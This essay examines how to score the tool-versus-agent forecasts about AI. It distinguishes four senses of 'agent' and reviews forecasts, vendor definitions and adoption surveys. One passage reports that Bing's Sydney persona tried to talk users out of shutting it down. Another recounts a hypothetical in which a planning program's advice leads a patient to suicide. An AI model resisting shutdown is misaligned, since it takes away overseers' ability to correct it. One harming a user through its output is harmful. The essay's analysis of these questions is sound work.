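# What counts as an agent when scoring the tool-versus-agent forecasts about AI

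## Why do people disagree about whether the tool-versus-agent forecasts came true?

Tool AI and Agent AI are two descriptions of how advanced artificial intelligence might work. A Tool AI presents information or options for people to act on, as a route planner shows a driver possible routes. An Agent AI carries out actions itself. From 2011 on, several writers forecast which description would prove right. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should expect tools by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted this, and the essayist Gwern Branwen forecast that agents would beat tools because they would be more intelligent and worth more money.

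In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, posted on 8 April, Ben_West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether they could now judge those predictions, 11 years after Karnofsky's 2012 essay. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Within two days he had several answers, which could not all be right unless they used the same words in different senses.

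Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, thought it fairly clear that development was heading by default toward the kind of agentic AGI that had worried MIRI, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building it. He also said what he would have to see within five years to conclude that he was wrong.

JP Addison gave two verdicts in one short comment because his reading of the forecast changed. He first thought both camps "fairly wrong". Single systems had become useful for far more things than the tool camp expected, he wrote, yet they were "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he would have expected a system to need agency before it became that capable. He was tempted to call the contest a draw. Then he reread Karnofsky and found the narrower claim that AI need not be agentic, which he allowed seemed to have predicted the current world.

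Another reader, Habryka, disputed the description "extremely non-agentic", saying that language models predict what humans write and humans are pretty agentic. He added that many people had talked with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that it had tried to talk them out of shutting it down. Addison replied that the judgment depended on what one had expected. The systems were agentic compared with a rock, Addison said, but an AI that could pass the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, ought to have shown much more initiative. Addison also said that ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, seemed to have had to coax OpenAI's GPT-4 into things that a system with even rudimentary agency "should" have been doing.

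RobertM, a fourth reader, did not know how to score the predictions and thought the distinction between tools and agents was "basically confused". He argued that a useful answer from a very capable Tool AI is a plan that steers events towards a narrow target. Once a system makes such plans better than people can, he thought, it hardly matters whether its builders also give it the means to act, and if they don't, people on the internet quickly will. He supported this by quoting some of Gwern's later writing, which argues that a person who checks each answer will miss things and will check less as trust grows, and that a clever enough tool will contain planning processes of its own.

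People in this exchange disagreed very little about the facts. Nobody denied that Sydney had pleaded with people or that GPT-4 had needed prodding. Habryka's evidence was that a chatbot could talk as if it had wishes, while Addison's was that a model did not get on with a job unprompted, and both can be true of the same model at the same time. Even Addison and Kokotajlo, at opposite ends of the argument, had similar expectations about the future. Addison still roughly believed the arguments that AIs would probably become agentic, and Kokotajlo was judging where development was going rather than what the systems of April 2023 could do.

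Most of the difference between Kokotajlo's view, that development was heading for agentic AGI by default, and Addison's "extremely non-agentic" comes from what each writer required of a system before calling it agentic. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. RobertM made a substantive claim about where the danger lies, and two people who agree on every definition can still reach different verdicts if they have different dates in mind.

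The word "agent" had long lacked an agreed definition. Simon Willison, a software developer, once asked people on Twitter what they meant by it and got 211 definitions, which he had Google's Gemini model sort into 13 groups. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, traces the problem to 1994, when the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reported a colleague's remark that "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers. Without a shared definition, Willison warns, people can spend their time "passionately discussing entirely different concepts".

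By September 2025 Willison thought that engineers, at least, had settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the same post he wrote that humans have agency because they can form their own goals and intentions, and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". He can consistently call these systems agents and deny that they have agency because he is using two ordinary senses of "agent". He also complained that OpenAI uses the word for both a feature that operates a web browser and a code library for programmers. In October 2025 he added another definition to his collection, from an OpenAI press pack: a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". A person could fairly read that as covering a great many things, including some household appliances.

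### How a language model becomes a working system

Distinguishing the senses of "agent" requires some knowledge of how language models work. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in some text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. To produce a sentence or a page, a program repeatedly chooses a piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers start with weights that produce nonsense and use an automatic procedure to adjust them repeatedly to improve the results.

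Pretraining is the first and largest round of adjustment. The model predicts the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, and the procedure changes the weights whenever the prediction is off. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, can continue almost any kind of text, including text in which people want things, make plans and plead for their lives. This is why Habryka thought it relevant that the models were predicting humans.

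Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Developers score the model's own outputs and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score may come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Unlike pretraining, which trains the model to match text that people have already written, reinforcement learning rewards any output that scores well, even one that no person has ever written.

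The model is still a function that turns text into text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. For that, developers write a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available actions, and the model produces text that names one of them. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or some limit stops it. A person may or may not approve each step.

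Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which is the model together with everything around it. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. People debating whether AI is a tool or an agent often don't make this distinction. When they say that "the AI" is or isn't an agent, they could mean the weights or the whole system. The difference matters because a scaffold can change what the system does without changing the weights.

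### Four senses of "agent"

In the **product label** sense, a system is an agent if its seller calls it an agent or agentic. Sellers may label the same product differently, as when one shop sells a kettle as "smart" because it connects to a phone and another sells it as plain. A buyer can learn from the label how the company wants people to think of the product, and perhaps something about what it does.

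Under the **loop with tools** definition, a system is an agent if software repeatedly feeds a model the results of its actions and the model chooses the next one. For example, a program booking a table for Friday would be an agent if its model found eight o'clock full and chose to try half past seven. A program that only listed restaurants with free tables would be a tool. So would one that followed a fixed script, trying eight o'clock and then giving up, because the model wouldn't choose any of the actions.

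In one sense, a model is an agent if it is an **outcome-trained policy**, meaning that reinforcement learning has adjusted its weights to make rewarded results more likely. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that maps situations to actions. This sense depends on how the model was trained, not on whether it wants anything, so a model that only answers questions in a chat window can qualify.

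**Internal goal-directedness** means that something inside the system represents a goal and selects behaviour because it serves that goal, even when circumstances change. A commuter whose train is cancelled takes the bus, and if the bus is full she calls a taxi or walks, because she is trying to reach her destination. The train also reaches the same station every morning, but only because the rails lead there, and it stops if something blocks them. This sense is the hardest to test because an observer who saw only arrivals on an ordinary day could not tell which of the two was pursuing a goal.

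None of these definitions implies another. A company can call any product an agent. A developer can run a base model in a loop with tools without any reinforcement learning, or train a model heavily with reinforcement learning and give it no tools. The definitions don't settle whether training on outcomes tends to produce goals inside a system, which is an empirical question.

The April 2023 replies fit these definitions fairly well, though this is a guess because nobody in the thread defined "agent". Kokotajlo had in mind long chains of action without human involvement, which means a loop with tools and perhaps more. Addison thought the systems lacked the initiative one would expect from a system with its own goals. Habryka pointed to behaviour that looked like it came from such goals, or from a good imitation of them. They hardly discussed training on outcomes, but it appears in the Gwern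 forecast that Ben_West quotes, where Agent AIs are explicitly systems built by reinforcement learning.

### What scoring a forecast involves

To score a claim such as "next winter will be cold", people also need a test, a date and a verdict. The test might be whether the average temperature at a named weather station from December to February falls below two degrees. The date is 1 March, when the readings are in. The verdict is then true or false, or unresolved if, for example, the station stopped recording in January.

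Metaculus, a website that has scored thousands of forecasters, uses written rules of this kind. It asks that people reading a question's terms be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies them. By its account, "When will the United States collapse?" doesn't meet this standard. A question about the country's score in a named report for the year 2050 does. It compares the resolution criteria, the rules that decide the outcome, to a legal contract. If two careful forecasters reasonably interpret the same criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts will be less informative regardless.

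Metaculus administrators don't have to resolve a question as yes or no. They resolve it as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and they annul it when the facts are clear but events have made one of the question's assumptions false. Forecasters get no score for either kind of question. This report counts both as unresolved, along with forecasts whose dates haven't come yet.

When Addison was tempted to call the contest a wash, he was judging that both sides had lost, which required a meaning for "agent". Someone who finds that meaning unsettled can't call the contest a draw, only unresolved. A forecaster's later change of mind doesn't resolve it either. A reader called Buck told Ben_West that Karnofsky's beliefs on the subject had changed a lot since 2012, but Karnofsky's score depends on what he wrote at the time.

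The sentences Ben_West quotes from Karnofsky and Gwern contain neither a test nor a date. Anyone scoring the forecasts now has to supply both, and can easily pick the sense of "agent" that favours their own side because they already know what AI companies built. Scorers can guard against this, at least partly, by choosing a definition of "agent" and writing down what would count against the forecast under that definition before they look at any system.

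## What exactly did the forecasters claim?

Most of the forecasts combine several claims, some of which can come true while others fail. Karnofsky claimed that a very intelligent Tool AI was possible, that people would build one before they built an Agent AI, that they would be slow to let it act, and that it would have no goals of its own. A single score for "the tool forecast" would hide which of these claims came true. The forecasters also meant different things by "agent", sometimes within one essay.

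### A program that ends with a report

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*) argued by phone, then by email for about six weeks, over whether the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was doing useful work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster at ten per cent or more. Karnofsky replied that if a computer could calculate the consequences of different actions, its designers could have it report them and do nothing else.

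He set out such a program in a few lines of code. It works out what the user wants, goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, and scores each outcome. The last line reports the action with the best score, along with predictions about what would follow from it. He called this the Google Maps AGI, because Google Maps compares routes and shows the driver the best one but doesn't drive the car. He thought only the prediction step would have to exceed what people and computers could do at the time.

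A year later, Karnofsky (2012) based his definitions of tools and agents on the program in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person to read, while an agent executes the action. He wrote that programmers could build most software either way. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed a list of candidate answers with a score for each.

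Under this wording, any system that carries out the action it has chosen is an agent. This is close to the loop with tools but requires less, since a program that picks one share to buy, buys it and stops would qualify even though it never receives the result. Karnofsky also used a stricter test in the same post, writing that Google Maps is not an agent because its operations are not driven by maximising a single quantity. He noted that an observer could fit a mathematical goal to any set of actions, so his test must concern what happens inside the program, which makes it much closer to internal goal-directedness.

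These tests can give different results. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposted this part of his argument for discussion, counted as agents both a robot that cleaned the living room and a script that checks servers and sends an email under certain conditions. The script executes an action, so it passes the looser test, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

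Karnofsky also allowed a tool to carry out a fixed set of safe, simple actions to gather data, such as querying Google's API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). If it needed more data, it would explain what to collect and why. People could then give it more autonomy in one field at a time, dropping a step of human review once they had seen that step work. He never said at what point a tool would become an agent, which makes some systems hard to score. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is a tool by his rule, but a program that searches, runs code, edits files and asks permission for one step in fifty could be either a tool that has been given a lot of autonomy or an agent.

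Karnofsky's 2012 post says that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all software so far could run as one. He had gone further in 2011. Tallinn told him that his argument worked only if the first AGI was overwhelmingly likely to be a Google Maps AGI, and Karnofsky replied that he thought it was. Tallinn restated the position as a probability above 99 per cent that, barring disasters, the first AGI would be of this kind, have no side effects, and not help anyone create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for the time being. Tallinn put his own probability below 10 per cent, and probably below 1. Hardly anyone else in this debate has given a probability.

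These claims are about the first AGI, which both men expected to be very powerful. Late in the emails, Tallinn defined it as a system that could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams. No system in 2026 fits that description, so strictly speaking the forecast can't be tested yet, and current products show only whether the default is holding on the way to AGI. Karnofsky moved away from the position and in 2016 published an account of how his views on advanced AI had changed.

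### Would people let the machine act?

Tallinn's best point in the emails was that it would take little to turn the tool into an agent. Someone would only need to connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step toward some goal and then carries it out. When he asked whether this would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". Tallinn had more or less described a scaffold, over ten years before developers began building them around language models.

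Both sides can therefore draw support from the fact that the two steps can be separated. If a programmer can replace the step that executes with one that reports, another programmer can swap it back. The commenter with the cleaning robot concluded that whoever has the technology for a tool AGI also has the technology for an agent AGI. Which of them gets used then depends on what people want. Karnofsky told Tallinn that people would not connect such software to anything that acts until they were very confident that it was safe. He called hooking Google Maps up to drive the car "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

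Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued the opposite with almost the same example, writing that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps. He thought Karnofsky had judged software by the small part of it that people see. Computers reallocate memory without asking the user, cars adjust their fuel mix without putting a suggestion on the dashboard, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people stay in the loop when their advice is useful enough to justify asking for it, which more often than not it isn't.

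This is strong evidence about software in general, and it counts against Karnofsky's premise that nearly all software works like Google Maps, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. A fuel controller does one narrow job that engineers understand well, and they test it before they put it in a car. This fits Karnofsky's rule that people hand over control once they are confident. Such examples can't show what people will do with software that they understand poorly and that could do nearly anything.

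Yudkowsky also claimed less in this reply than people tend to credit him with. He argued that a tool wasn't the obvious suggestion, but allowed that it "might be the right suggestion", and he did not forecast that the first AGI would be an agent. In support, he named researchers and authors, from Marvin Minsky to Isaac Asimov, who had thought about the dangers of AI without proposing a tool. This is evidence of what people found obvious, not of what they would build. One commenter answered that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, both prominent in AI, thought a tool was the most likely approach.

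The economic forecast that people usually have in mind comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that Gwern has since revised. Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a person's step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, then a machine that did the rest instantly would make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision can therefore at most double its present speed, however good its software becomes.

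As the machine improves, removing the person saves a larger share of the time. Suppose the machine's part of a job takes nine minutes and the person's takes one. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. Once the machine needs only one minute, removing the person saves half. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, and later players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, wins came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

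Gwern therefore expects people to prefer agents systematically unless the agents are "considerably worse". He allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there". In this part of the essay, an agent is a system that acts without a person approving each step, so a loop with tools counts if it doesn't need approval on every turn. The prediction about what people will prefer could turn out false, for instance if firms kept paying people to approve every action long after the software had matched them. A scorer should leave out the sentence about pressure, because no outcome could show it to be false.

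### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's more unusual claim is that agents will also be better at thinking. In an earlier post that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky similarly argued that a machine that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what knowledge to acquire and find a good answer among an enormous number of bad ones. Karnofsky thought this was vague, and said it ignored how modern software already optimises powerfully in tool mode.

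Yudkowsky made a more concrete objection in his 2012 reply. Karnofsky's program goes through all possible actions, but even Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes, and no computer could come close to checking every action in an open-ended problem. The program must therefore choose which plans to consider. Yudkowsky called this choice one of four "magical" parts of the design, meaning that nobody had said how they would work. The others were understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, and explaining the result.

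A program's report is useful only if a person can follow it. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by pointing to billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to follow. Yudkowsky argued that to write a useful report, a program would have to select its words according to their predicted effect on the reader, and would therefore be choosing actions. In an example from a forum reader, Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

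Karnofsky answered in the comments and tried to keep goals out of the reporting step. He proposed a program that would compute the best policy for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would print the policy by a fixed procedure and contain no instructions for carrying it out. People would read the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and automate more only after seeing reliably good results. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals concern only its own sensory input, and that nobody could tell what its internal models of the world were about. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could explain an alien plan to people.

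Yudkowsky had already written in the reply itself that the insides of an agent and of a "planning Oracle", his name for a tool AGI, "would look a lot more similar than the outsides", since both would need, for example, a predictive model of the world. "Agent" here refers to internal goal-directedness or something close to it. His claim is about how very capable systems must work, so it could be true even if companies sold only tools.

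Gwern applies this idea to learning, claiming that a system that can choose what to look at and what to try will learn more than one limited to the data it was given. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, as a Tool AI would. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in those games. Similarly, a robot arm could not learn to grip from a record of random movements, because hardly any of them would end in a grip. It has to try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. In these examples, "agent" means an outcome-trained policy, which is consistent with Gwern's opening definition of Agent AIs as "autonomous reinforcement-learning AIs".

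Karnofsky had forecast the opposite on this point. He told Tallinn that trial and error could in theory produce a superhuman chess player, because a computer can simulate chess, but he found it hard to imagine the method producing an AGI, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the entire world. He expected people to work out how human prediction works and then run it on better hardware. This is his only claim that depends on outcome training, and people who score him on the tool-agent question rarely mention it.

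Gwern supports the intelligence claim with what he calls a "trivial proof". An agent can behave exactly like a tool by only communicating, so it does as well as the tool where actions don't help and can do better where they do. Let *T* be the set of ways a tool can behave, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V* the score that a way of behaving earns. Because *A* contains *T*, the highest *V* in *A* cannot be lower than the highest *V* in *T*. This is true by definition and isn't specific to AI. A cook who owns a knife and a food processor can always chop onions at least as fast as a cook who owns only a knife, because she can use just the knife.

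She won't necessarily be faster tonight, because she may misjudge when the machine is worth the washing-up. Gwern concedes that an AI agent similarly needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. The inequality also permits a tie, and he grants that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent. So the definition implies only that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. We need evidence to determine whether developers can find that agent, how much better it is and what it costs to train. The comparison also depends heavily on what *V* includes. For example, a buyer who worries about expensive mistakes may prefer a less capable system because it is easier to check.

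A bigger difficulty is how much Gwern counts as an action. His list starts inside the network, with attention (a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others) and deciding how long to compute. Next come choosing training examples, setting hyperparameters (such as how far each round of training moves the weights) and designing the network, followed by experiments in the outside world. Developers build nearly every large language model around attention, and they all tune hyperparameters. By this list, a model that only predicts text has some "agentiness", and so does a route planner that looks at promising roads first.

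Most of these choices fall outside all four senses of "agent". A language model learns where to direct attention through ordinary pretraining, without any rewards, and a hyperparameter search can produce a network that only answers questions. Gwern may well be right that such choices improve performance. But if they are enough to make a system an agent, the intelligence claim can hardly fail, because almost every competitive system would count as an agent. A fair test has to use the narrower meaning and compare models trained on outcomes with models that have only learned to predict.

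The revisions matter here too, because a forecast should get credit only for what it contained at the time. Gwern cites research from as late as 2022 and describes Pentagon papers from 2019, so those passages can't be original. Another late addition affects the definition of Tool AIs. The essay introduces them as systems limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, which would cover pretraining. In an aside, Gwern then remarks on how well GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents through prediction alone, and adds that imitation learning is also a form of reinforcement learning. Accepting the aside means reclassifying pretrained models from tools to agents after seeing how they turned out. Neither the argument about slow humans nor the superset argument depends on anything later than 2016, so it seems reasonable, though not certain, to treat them as the original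 forecast.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagreed in 2023 about where the intelligence comes from. He accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not insist on keeping humans in the loop. But he expected most of the intelligence to come from very large models that are trained to predict and then left unchanged, with a small added layer to adapt them to each use. He put the predictor's share of the training computation at 99.9 per cent for GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT. On this view, tools and agents would specialise more than they would compete. Later training budgets can confirm or refute a figure like that, but it does not measure the predictor's share of the intelligence, because a short final stage of training could still change a great deal about what a model can do.

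### When does a service become an agent?

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI would come as a large collection of services. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about the report, describes a service as something that maps inputs to outputs in one field and does not improve itself. Different services might help with parts of AI research, but human researchers would apply the services' insights and build the next system. Someone could in theory automate the whole process, though it would be nobody's first choice.

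This scheme included agents as one class of product that provides services. Drexler agreed that a self-improving, general-purpose agent was possible and assumed that someone would build one eventually. In a post that *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated". His forecast is about how agents fare against services, so their presence on the market doesn't count against him. Gwern, in a list of further reading, summarizes the forecast as the view that narrow tool AI "will nevertheless win out economically" despite the benefits of agency.

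Drexler and Gwern disagree less directly than that suggests, because to some extent they use "agent" to mean different things. For Drexler, software is more of an agent the more areas its goals cover and the further ahead they reach. One of Gwern's standard examples is a trading program, because people are too slow to approve each order. The developers of such a program might do all the training beforehand, with people reviewing the strategy, so that the finished program only responds to patterns in prices and has no objective beyond the next trade. It would still place orders all day without asking anyone, so it would count as an agent in Gwern's economic argument. By Drexler's standard it would be a service, since its task is narrow and its horizon is short. If a bank bought it, both could cite the sale as evidence for their forecasts.

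### The claims side by side

None of the forecasters set a date or predicted what sellers would call their products. They also compared agents with different rivals. Gwern's agents have to beat a Tool AI whose every action needs a person's approval, while the agents in Drexler's forecast have to beat a market of specialised services, some of which already act on their own.

| Forecaster | Claim | Sense of "agent" in the wording | Date given | Compared with |
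|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2011 | The first AGI will very probably be a tool | A system that executes the action it has chosen | None; falls due with the first AGI | An AGI that acts |
| Karnofsky, 2011 | People will not connect a tool to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe | Near to loop with tools | None | People handing over control sooner |
| Karnofsky, 2011 | Trial and error is unlikely to produce an AGI | Outcome-trained policy | None | People working out the method themselves |
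| Tallinn, 2011 | A trivial "master" program would turn the tool into an agent | Loop with tools | None | The same tool without the loop |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Tool mode is the default, and a tool has no driving goal | Execution, and internal goal-directedness | None | An agent that maximises some quantity |
| Yudkowsky, 2012 | Much software already acts without asking, so a tool is not the obvious default | A system that acts without approval | None; describes software of the time | Software that advises people |
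| Yudkowsky, 2012 | A planning oracle and an agent would be more alike inside than outside | Near to internal goal-directedness | None | Their outward behaviour |
| Gwern, 2016 | People will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse | Loop with tools, without approval of each step | None | Tool AI with people approving its actions |
| Gwern, 2016 | The best agent will be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so | Outcome-trained policy, and in places any part that makes a choice | None | The best Tool AI |
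| Drexler, 2019 | Narrow services will win out economically, with agents as one product among them | A system with broad, long-range goals | None | General-purpose agents |
| Barak, 2023 | Large static predictors will do most of the intellectual work | Outcome-trained policy | None | The contribution of reinforcement learning |

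## Does a product count as an agent because it is sold as one?

None of the forecasts is about labels, so a label can't settle any of them by itself. A scorer also can't count agents by reading advertisements, because sellers define "agent" so differently that the same program can be an agent at one company and not at another. The label would be useful evidence if companies gave it only to products that worked in a certain way.

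### What sellers mean by the word

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for programmers, has the strictest wording. It requires a language model to run the workflow by choosing the next step, detecting when the job is finished, and handing control back to the user if something fails. The model must also choose among tools that look things up or change things in other systems. OpenAI states that simple chatbots, classifiers and programs that call a model once "are not agents". In its example of payment fraud, a conventional program flags payments that meet preset criteria, while an agent also uses context and may flag a suspicious payment that breaks no rule.

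OpenAI uses the word "agent" more loosely in the same guide's sample code. In one sample, the "agent" has to name the capital of the USA. A model hardly needs a tool for that, and OpenAI's software ends the loop as soon as the model replies without calling one, so on that run the agent would do what an ordinary chatbot does. OpenAI can reasonably name a program after what it can do, but anyone counting agents by name would count this one too.

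Microsoft defines agents much more broadly. Its *AI Agents FAQ* describes an agent as a system that achieves a set goal by acting on what it perceives, and includes "simple, rule-based programs". A Microsoft product page describes a range of agents that starts with "simple prompt-and-response agents", which are roughly what OpenAI rules out. A training page, *AI agent components*, also treats retrieving information as a job for an agent. Yet elsewhere Microsoft writes that agents "go beyond simply following instructions", which would exclude the rule-based programs in its FAQ.

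Two firms that advise buyers use the term more narrowly. The research company Gartner (2025) recommends agents for work that needs decisions, automation for routine workflows, and assistants for simple retrieval. *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously.

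### A script that chases invoices

Suppose a company sells a program called Collections Agent. Every morning it reads a list of unpaid invoices. It emails the customer a reminder when an invoice is 30 days old and a firmer one at 45 days, then adds the customer's name to a list for staff at 60. The program has a goal (getting invoices paid), an input (the date) and an action (sending an email), so it qualifies as an agent under Microsoft's FAQ. It fails OpenAI's test because it doesn't use a model to make decisions.

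The difference matters when a customer replies that she paid last week under her maiden name. The script can't read her reply, so it sends her the firmer letter on day 45. A system that met OpenAI's definition could read the message, search the bank records for the amount, and delay the letter or ask a member of staff.

Suppose the seller then adds a language model to write each email in a friendlier tone. The seller can truthfully advertise the product as using AI, but fixed code still determines who gets an email and when. The product therefore still fails OpenAI's test, and the customer still gets her letter.

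Taken literally, the definitions sort these products and some similar ones as follows.

| Product | Microsoft's broad wording | OpenAI | Gartner | Tinkoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice script | Agent | Not an agent | Automation | Not an agent |
| Invoice script with a model writing the emails | Agent | Not an agent | Automation | Not an agent, since it doesn't plan |
| Chatbot that answers one question at a time | Agent | Not an agent | Chatbot or assistant | Not an agent |
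| Program that looks up answers in company documents | Agent | Depends on whether the model runs the search | Assistant | Probably not an agent |
| Model that reads replies, checks payments and picks the next step | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Microsoft's broad usage has some support outside marketing. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees, such as representing its surroundings, planning and learning. They see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps the room and checks the floor for dust is a limited kind of agent. They also note that a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic capacity, responding to a stimulus in a fixed way, and that people don't credit it with much agency. The invoice script is closer to the light switch. Treating agency as a matter of degree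 is sensible, but counting the agents on a market that way requires choosing a cut-off first.

### Agent washing

Gartner calls selling products like the invoice script as agents "agent washing". In a June 2025 press release, it accused many vendors of rebranding chatbots, assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office routines) without adding substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real, which is less than 7 per cent if "thousands" means at least 2,000.

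Gartner didn't explain in its press release how it got this number, and it named no test or list of vendors. It also reported a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025, in which 19 per cent said their organisations had made significant investments in agentic AI and 42 per cent said conservative ones. Because the poll was about the attendees' own organisations, it can't show which vendors are genuine. The trade publication ITPro reported the figure as 130 real products rather than vendors, although a single vendor may sell several.

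Gartner sells advice on agentic AI, and its press release refers clients to a further report on how to avoid failure with it. A buyer who believes that most vendors are mislabelling their products has more reason to buy that advice. This is a good reason to ask how Gartner made its estimate, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong. Some vendors almost certainly do relabel products as agents. How much of this is misleading depends on the definition of "agent", since a seller who calls a chatbot an agent is using the word much as Microsoft does.

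The same uncertainty affects Gartner's forecast that a third of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. Unlike the tool and agent forecasts, this one has a date and a number. A scorer would still have to know what Gartner counts as agentic, because by the definition in Microsoft's FAQ, much office software would have qualified years ago.

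### What companies report about themselves

Adoption surveys rely on buyers to decide what counts as an agent. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and asked to what extent their organisations were using AI agents in each of several business functions. The question included the definition given above. Among the 595 respondents from organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent reported scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share among respondents from smaller organisations stayed at about 22 per cent.

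The rise of 13 points is probably more than noise, because chance alone could move the 40 per cent by only about four points either way if the 595 were a random sample. Relabelling alone doesn't easily explain the rise either, because small firms would have bought renamed products too, and their share should also have gone up. A real change at large firms seems more likely, although sellers could be relabelling mainly the products they sell to those firms.

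It is harder to tell what changed. Respondents who have read the definition still have to apply it to software they may know mostly from the sales material. The definition also concerns what a system is *capable* of doing autonomously, so a firm whose staff approve every step can answer yes, although in Gwern's economic argument that firm is still using a tool. The 40 per cent measures how many respondents believe their organisations have moved such products beyond a pilot, not how much work the products do or how often a person checks it.

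The earnings figures can't fill this gap. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 per cent of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT (profit before interest and tax) to AI. They call this essentially unchanged from 2025, when Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) put it at 39 per cent. The flat share doesn't show that agents don't pay, because the question covered every use of AI, including chatbots, and the answers don't show how much agents contributed. The share could also stay level while firms that already profited from AI came to profit more. There is little sign of that at the top, though, since the group that credited AI with at least 5 per cent of EBIT and called its impact significant stayed at about 6 per cent of respondents.

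Another answer in the survey is closer to a record of behaviour. Thirty-two per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with agentic coding tools. This is still a self-report, but respondents are less likely to be wrong about a definite event, such as declining a purchase, than about whether a product plans autonomously.

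Chai and Railton cite a poll by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of enterprise AI were "exploring or developing" agents. That phrase covers both a developer who has read some documentation and one who runs a finished system, so the figure doesn't show how many were at either stage. IBM also sells a platform for building agents. The poll is decent evidence that developers were interested in agents, but very weak evidence of what they had built.

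### Replacing the label with a checklist

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to select agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by what products could do. They admitted 30 of 95 candidates, judging each as it stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task without help, though it could ask the user about critical decisions. It had to break a broad request into parts, which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls on its own. It had to choose its tools and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. It also had to cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks. The invoice script works unsupervised but would fail every other condition.

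These conditions are much more useful to a scorer than a label. But the resulting count doesn't show how many products sold as agents are genuine, because the 95 candidates weren't a fair sample of those products. One of the prompts the researchers used to find candidates already asked for systems that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots".

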